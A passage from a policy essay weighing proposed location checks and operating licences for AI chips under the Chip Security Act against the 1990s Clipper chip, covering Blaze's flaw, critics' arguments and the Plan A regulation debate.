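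2. The caller's chip encrypted a copy of the session key with its own permanent key. Two federal agencies each held half of every chip's permanent key.
3. The chip combined the encrypted copy with its serial number and a 16-bit checksum, a short number used to detect errors. It sent the resulting 128-bit package, called the Law Enforcement Access Field, along with the call.
4. The receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had accepted the package as valid.
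5. Investigators who intercepted the call could read the serial number, ask the agencies for the two halves of the permanent key, and recover the session key.

### What Blaze found

The weakness was in the fourth step. The receiving chip did not know the caller's permanent key, so it could not tell whether the package really contained the session key. It could only test the checksum. Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, showed that a user could pass this test by guessing. A random package had a one in 2¹⁶ chance of being accepted, and his prototype card took 38 milliseconds to try each one. On average, the search would take

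2¹⁶ × 0.038 seconds ≈ 2,490 seconds,

or about 42 minutes. Sixty cards working together could do it in under 45 seconds. That was still awkward for a telephone call, but acceptable for email or stored files. The recipient's chip would then work normally, while an investigator who opened the package would find random numbers instead of a key.

The flaw therefore let users escape government surveillance but did not let anybody read their messages. Blaze wrote that his methods in some sense made users safer, and NIST (1994), the government's standards agency, replied that his findings did not undermine users' security or privacy. *The New York Times* accurately headlined its story "Flaw Found in Federal Plan for Wiretapping".

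A 32-bit checksum would have increased the average search time on one card to about five years, but fitting it in would have required redesigning the system or giving investigators less of the session key. Blaze also considered chips that destroyed themselves after too many wrong guesses, but an attacker could then have disabled an honest user's chip by adding noise to the line. Rajaraman and colleagues found a similar problem when they simulated location locks for AI chips: a strict rule locked out honest owners.

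Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed even without the flaw. The stored keys would have attracted spies, and Clipper required special hardware when software could increasingly do the same job for almost nothing. Criminals also had little reason to choose encryption the government had announced it could read. Only AT&T made a full product with the system. The government tried to revive the idea as "key recovery", then gave up and relaxed its export rules by the end of the decade.

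The harm officials feared was also slow to appear. When Blaze looked back, the latest annual wiretap report showed that investigators had encountered encryption in six of 3,194 cases, and it had not prevented them from getting the evidence in any of the six. Supporters of chip tracking can fairly say that the problem they want to solve is less hypothetical, since smugglers have already taken large numbers of AI chips to China.

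### How later critics describe the flaw

The flaw Blaze found in the Clipper chip let users close its backdoor. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes the Chip Security Act, wrongly says the flaw "allowed unauthorized access through this very backdoor". Nvidia's claim that the flaws could let "malicious parties" tamper with the software is vague enough to mislead. Blaze's method did involve altered software, but users would have altered it themselves.

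Ma and Wu (2025), in *警惕!芯片安装“后门”,招数不少* ("Beware! There are many tricks for installing backdoors in chips"), repeated Nvidia's version in the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* and used it to attack American intelligence agencies. They added an example from the security company Qianxin about Intel's Management Engine, a small controller that accompanies almost all Intel processors. In 2017, researchers at a Russian company found a hidden setting, which the NSA may have requested, that disables the controller. Ma and Wu called this setting a backdoor switch, but it turns off the controller, not the main processor, and an owner who distrusted the controller might want to use it.

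Yuyuan Tantian, the account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, claimed that after Clipper failed, Washington learned to handle encryption backdoors discreetly, but it gave no example. Clipper itself is a better reason for Chinese suspicion, because the American government asked a company to put a backdoor in a commercial product and the company agreed.

Blaze's discovery supports Rohlf's 2024 argument that owners will find ways around controls on hardware they possess, but it isn't evidence that outsiders will break into AI chips. Blaze expected people to share software patches that defeated Clipper, as others had shared ways to pirate cable television. If a smuggler defeated a chip's location check in the same way, the government would lose track of the chip, but honest owners would be no less secure.

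### Testing the comparison part by part

The table compares Clipper with published designs for location checks and operating licences.

| Part of the Clipper scheme | Does it apply to location checks? | Does it apply to operating licences? |
|---|---|---|
| The government stores a copy of every device's key | No | No, though the issuer has a valuable key of its own |
| The government can read the content | No | No |
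| Outsiders cannot examine important parts | Possibly | Possibly |
| Attackers have a central target | Partly | Yes |
| Foreign customers lose trust | Yes | Yes, more strongly |

In a location check, the private key stays inside the chip, so someone who broke into the verifier's systems could not impersonate the chip. A manufacturer could recreate Clipper's problem by keeping copies of the private keys, because anyone who stole them could make smuggled chips appear to be somewhere else. The issuer of operating licences does not need copies of owners' keys either. It has to protect its licence-signing key, but stealing that key would not reveal anyone's data.

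Clipper's whole purpose was to give access to content, and the comparison with these two features is weakest on that point. A timed reply contains no information about a chip's work, and a licence can expire without anyone knowing what the chip was doing. Clipper compares much better with "workload verification", which the original Chip Security Act required officials to study, and with the processor in FlexHEG that inspects data entering and leaving a chip. The designers of either would have to show that nobody could use it to read private data.

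The government announced Clipper's backdoor publicly but kept secret the encryption method, called Skipjack, and the details of the access field. Disclosing that a control exists is therefore not enough to distinguish it from Clipper. Outsiders also have to be able to test it, as Blaze did after the NSA lent him prototype cards and agreed that he could publish his results.

Nvidia has published the code for its Fleet Intelligence agent, which makes that software easier to examine than Clipper was. But much of the code that runs the chip remains closed. Liu Xinran, a researcher at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications quoted by Ma and Wu, says this makes it hard to quickly rule out a backdoor in the H20. His point is sound, but it would apply even if nobody had proposed a location check.

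A thief who obtained Clipper's stored keys could have decrypted conversations. Stolen location records would show roughly where AI chips were and perhaps who owned them, which could help a spy or saboteur but would not expose the owner's work. An attack on a licensing service could stop the chips by blocking renewals for long enough, whereas an attack on Clipper's key store could not have had a similar effect. Critics who concentrate on Clipper's threat to privacy would miss this risk to the owner's operations.

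The dispute over the H20 showed that a proposal can damage foreign trust before it becomes law. China's internet regulator cited American calls for tracking when it summoned Nvidia. Shortly before the House committee's vote in March 2026, DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* warned that compulsory tracking would make American government control appear to be growing, though it accepted that companies might have good commercial reasons to verify locations. The distinction between compulsory tracking and commercial verification became less clear in November, when Nvidia required some foreign customers to use its software for government audits.

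Loss of trust would probably affect AI chip sales more slowly than it affected Clipper. A company that disliked Clipper in the 1990s could use encryption software instead, but a company that dislikes tracking has few other places to buy advanced chips, so it might accept the tracking for now and look for another supplier later.

In support of the bill, CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* lists three differences between timed replies and Clipper: timed replies need no new hardware, do not give access to data, and belong to a public process controlled by companies. The first two are correct. The third may understate the government's role, because the May 2025 bill would have let the Commerce Secretary keep a register of chips' locations and users. None of the three would answer an objection to operating licences, which are a different feature.

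### The Center's case against the Chip Security Act

Luke O'Grady's article for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law is the fullest security critique of the bill. It covers the version introduced in May 2025. O'Grady does not say who funds the Center, but he mentions that it has long opposed encryption backdoors, including in comments on Britain's Investigatory Powers Act.

O'Grady is mainly concerned that the bill would give attackers a new point of entry. Manufacturers sell the same chips in the United States and allied countries, so a flaw in the location mechanism might reveal where American government and military chips are, or even let an attacker disable them. Older chips could keep such flaws for years, adding to the work of security teams that already struggle with products their makers no longer support.

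A location check has no stop command, but if it is badly written and accepts messages from outside, an attacker could use it to take over the machine it runs on and shut it down. The question is how much risk the check would add. The CAIS Action Fund replies that AI chips already have remote attestation, that large cloud companies use it, and that Nvidia already has secure channels for managing customers' machines. Developers have also built working prototypes of location checks on H100s.

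A check built on these existing functions would add some new code and a set of landmark servers, but no new hardware. That is a good reply to the claim that the check would need a specially built way into the chip. The new code could still be unsafe, and a data centre that currently blocks outside connections would take on more risk than one already using remote management. Later versions of the bill reduce this problem by allowing audits or certificates instead, and the June 2026 amendment exempts chips inside the United States.

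The Center also argues that the bill's study of further mechanisms would in effect lead to a kill switch. O'Grady warns that a shutdown could endanger lives if hospitals or critical infrastructure had no backup. He cites the CNAS and RAND reports as evidence that officials might choose such a feature. That inference was reasonable in 2025, although a study would not itself require the feature. His claim that CNAS would make users report processing data to manufacturers is less accurate, because CNAS wanted users to be able to prove specific facts without handing over the underlying data.

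O'Grady also doubts that location checks would work, saying that timing methods are often unreliable for finding a precise location and that other methods are easy to fake. Supporters have invited this objection by promising too much precision. The CAIS Action Fund says timed replies can place a chip within about 50 miles, or 80 km. For a single server to prove that, the reply would have to arrive within 0.8 milliseconds, so the server would have to be nearby and the connection almost perfect. Several servers could narrow the area further, but only if enough of them were in the right places. Showing that a chip is outside China is usually much easier and would be enough for the bill's main purpose.

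Even an accurate location may reveal little about who is using a chip. O'Grady gives the example of a server in Singapore that might belong to an American cloud company or to a Chinese shell company training an AI model. Joseph Hoefer uses almost the same example in *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Tech Policy Press, May 2025). Both are right that timed replies cannot tell these cases apart. But a smuggler who promised to keep chips in Singapore and moved them to Shenzhen would struggle to explain the missing replies.

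Location software can also be deceived. *The Chip Security Act*, a supportive paper from the Foundation for American Innovation, concedes that checks in software or firmware are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, which would need much more research. As a compromise, it suggests running the check inside the protected area that some AI chips already have for confidential work. This would make the program harder for the chip's owner to alter, and a large smuggling operation would have to fake the locations of thousands of chips. Clipper is a reason for caution, because it was also tamper-resistant and Blaze got around it without opening the chip.

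Finally, O'Grady argues that extra components, power use and processing would slow American AI development, and that constant monitoring would divert manufacturers' money from research. This would be a serious objection if every chip needed new hardware, but it is a weak one against software that answers an occasional challenge. His warning that customers might turn to Chinese suppliers is stronger, since their reaction would depend on whom they trusted as well as on the chip's speed.

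### Who else has spoken

Few well-known security researchers have taken a public position on the bill. Rohlf's 2024 criticism was about the CNAS and RAND proposals. Blaze's two papers are about Clipper, and both predate the debate over AI chips. Schneier relayed China's accusation against the H20 in August 2025 without giving an opinion.

One of Schneier's readers, Clive Robinson, shared Petrie's doubt that a shutdown command would reach a chip in a shielded building. He thought a designer would instead have to make the chip depend on regular "stay alive" messages, and that such a system would be obvious to the owner. An H20 that needed frequent permission, for example, would eventually stop working in a laboratory with no outside connection.

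The blogger thedavidsj, who writes that he played a leading role in advising the US government on AI chip export controls, raises a more general doubt. In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, he says he spent many months looking for a way to block only excessively risky computing while protecting the privacy and freedom of almost everyone else, and concluded that there was probably none. This is a serious objection to chips that would restrict computing based on what it is used for, and Petrie and colleagues accept part of it for FlexHEG. It does not apply to location checks, which do not depend on what a chip is computing. The blogger also accepts that some controls on AI chips are justified.

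Others worry that governments would misuse a mechanism that worked. *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, an opinion article from May 2024, warns of "function creep", in which a tool introduced for one purpose acquires others. For example, police might adopt facial recognition to find missing children and end up using it for mass surveillance. Similarly, a government might use chip controls to stop computing it found inconvenient, or to help companies it favoured. The danger is greatest for operating licences and for chips that accept new rules after the sale, because the government could extend its control without new hardware.

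Neither the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, nor the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is known to have made a statement on the Chip Security Act, though the history of the main civil-liberties groups makes them easy to cite as opponents. The EFF opposed Clipper and called key escrow "key surrender". It repeated the phrase in an article 22 years after Clipper appeared, but that article was about encryption, not AI chips.

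The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) also opposed Clipper, but we can't infer its view of a location check from that, because a location check does not weaken anyone's encryption. We also can't infer the positions of the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology on this bill from their general commitment to privacy. Anyone who claims that "civil-liberties groups" oppose the Act should be able to name the group and the statement.

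### Could the controls spread to home computers?

Ordinary computer owners have a more personal worry, which came up in a 2026 argument about Plan A, a proposal from the research group AI Futures Project. Under the plan, the United States and China would jointly regulate AI chips so that neither could secretly break the agreement. Critics called it an "Orwellian dystopia", and the blogger Scott Alexander replied with *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* on Astral Codex Ten.

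Alexander compares Plan A with American rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register, keep records and submit to inspections. The rules annoy doctors and patients and sometimes contribute to shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14 and most people are no less free. He estimates that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries by regulatory burden. He also writes that the Trump administration had introduced several strict rules for chipmakers and their customers that January without anyone calling them dystopian.

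The comparison with medicine rules works for registration and inspection, but not for Plan A's proposal to eventually give chips cryptographic software that would let either China or the United States halt their work at any time. Medicine regulators cannot disable a pill after it is sold. In a footnote, Alexander accepts "cruder kill switches" until the software is ready. He gives a good answer to people who fear that inspectors will watch everyone, but not to a data-centre owner in India whose chips either foreign government could stop.

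Alexander argues that the plan covers specialised chips such as the H100, which costs about $40,000, rather than home computers, and that linking ordinary machines is a poor substitute. The largest decentralised training run so far reached about 0.1 per cent of the scale of a leading model. Plan A estimates that training one leading model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, too many to gather in secret.

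The exemption has a limit. If production of consumer hardware were on course to roughly double from its current level, Plan A suggests capping it, redesigning consumer chips so they could not train AI, or both. Alexander expects production to reach this point in the mid-2030s at current growth rates. He counts a temporary tax on consumer hardware among the plan's drawbacks, along with a ban on training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

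In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, one reader objected most strongly to redesigned chips. He had built his home computer in 2016 from cheap, old server parts and wanted to keep doing so. He did not want "DRM on my hardware", meaning digital restrictions on its use, and had already avoided Nvidia's graphics cards because they limited cryptocurrency mining. Although an H100 is expensive now, the server chips that companies use today may be affordable second-hand in ten years, and Plan A would require government permission to resell them.

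Several readers doubted that a chip unable to train AI could still be useful for other work, because graphics and AI both rely on large numbers of multiplications and additions. Others replied that AI chips are much more specialised and that a law does not need a perfect dividing line. One cited American food rules, which allow an average of three rodent hairs in 100 grams of apple butter but not four.

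A critic answered that chipmakers, unlike apple-butter makers, would profit from getting as close as possible to the limit. They would design the most powerful chip that escaped the rule, AI developers would buy it, and the government would extend the rule. Something like this has already happened with export controls. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with earlier rules, and the government then restricted it. CNAS reports that the October 2023 rules also reached beyond data centres, requiring permission to export certain consumer graphics processors.

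That is evidence that the range of controlled chips can grow. But an export permit does not let anyone interfere with a home computer, and the current Chip Security Act bill would not apply to chips inside the United States. Hobbyists have more reason to fear the later stages of Plan A than this bill.

The reader with the home-built computer suggested a compromise: raising the threshold for regulation as technology improved, so that home machines always stayed below it. This would protect hobbyists, but their machines might eventually be able to train models that governments now consider dangerous. Plan A's redesigned chips are meant to prevent that, so adopting his threshold would mean giving up part of the plan's purpose.
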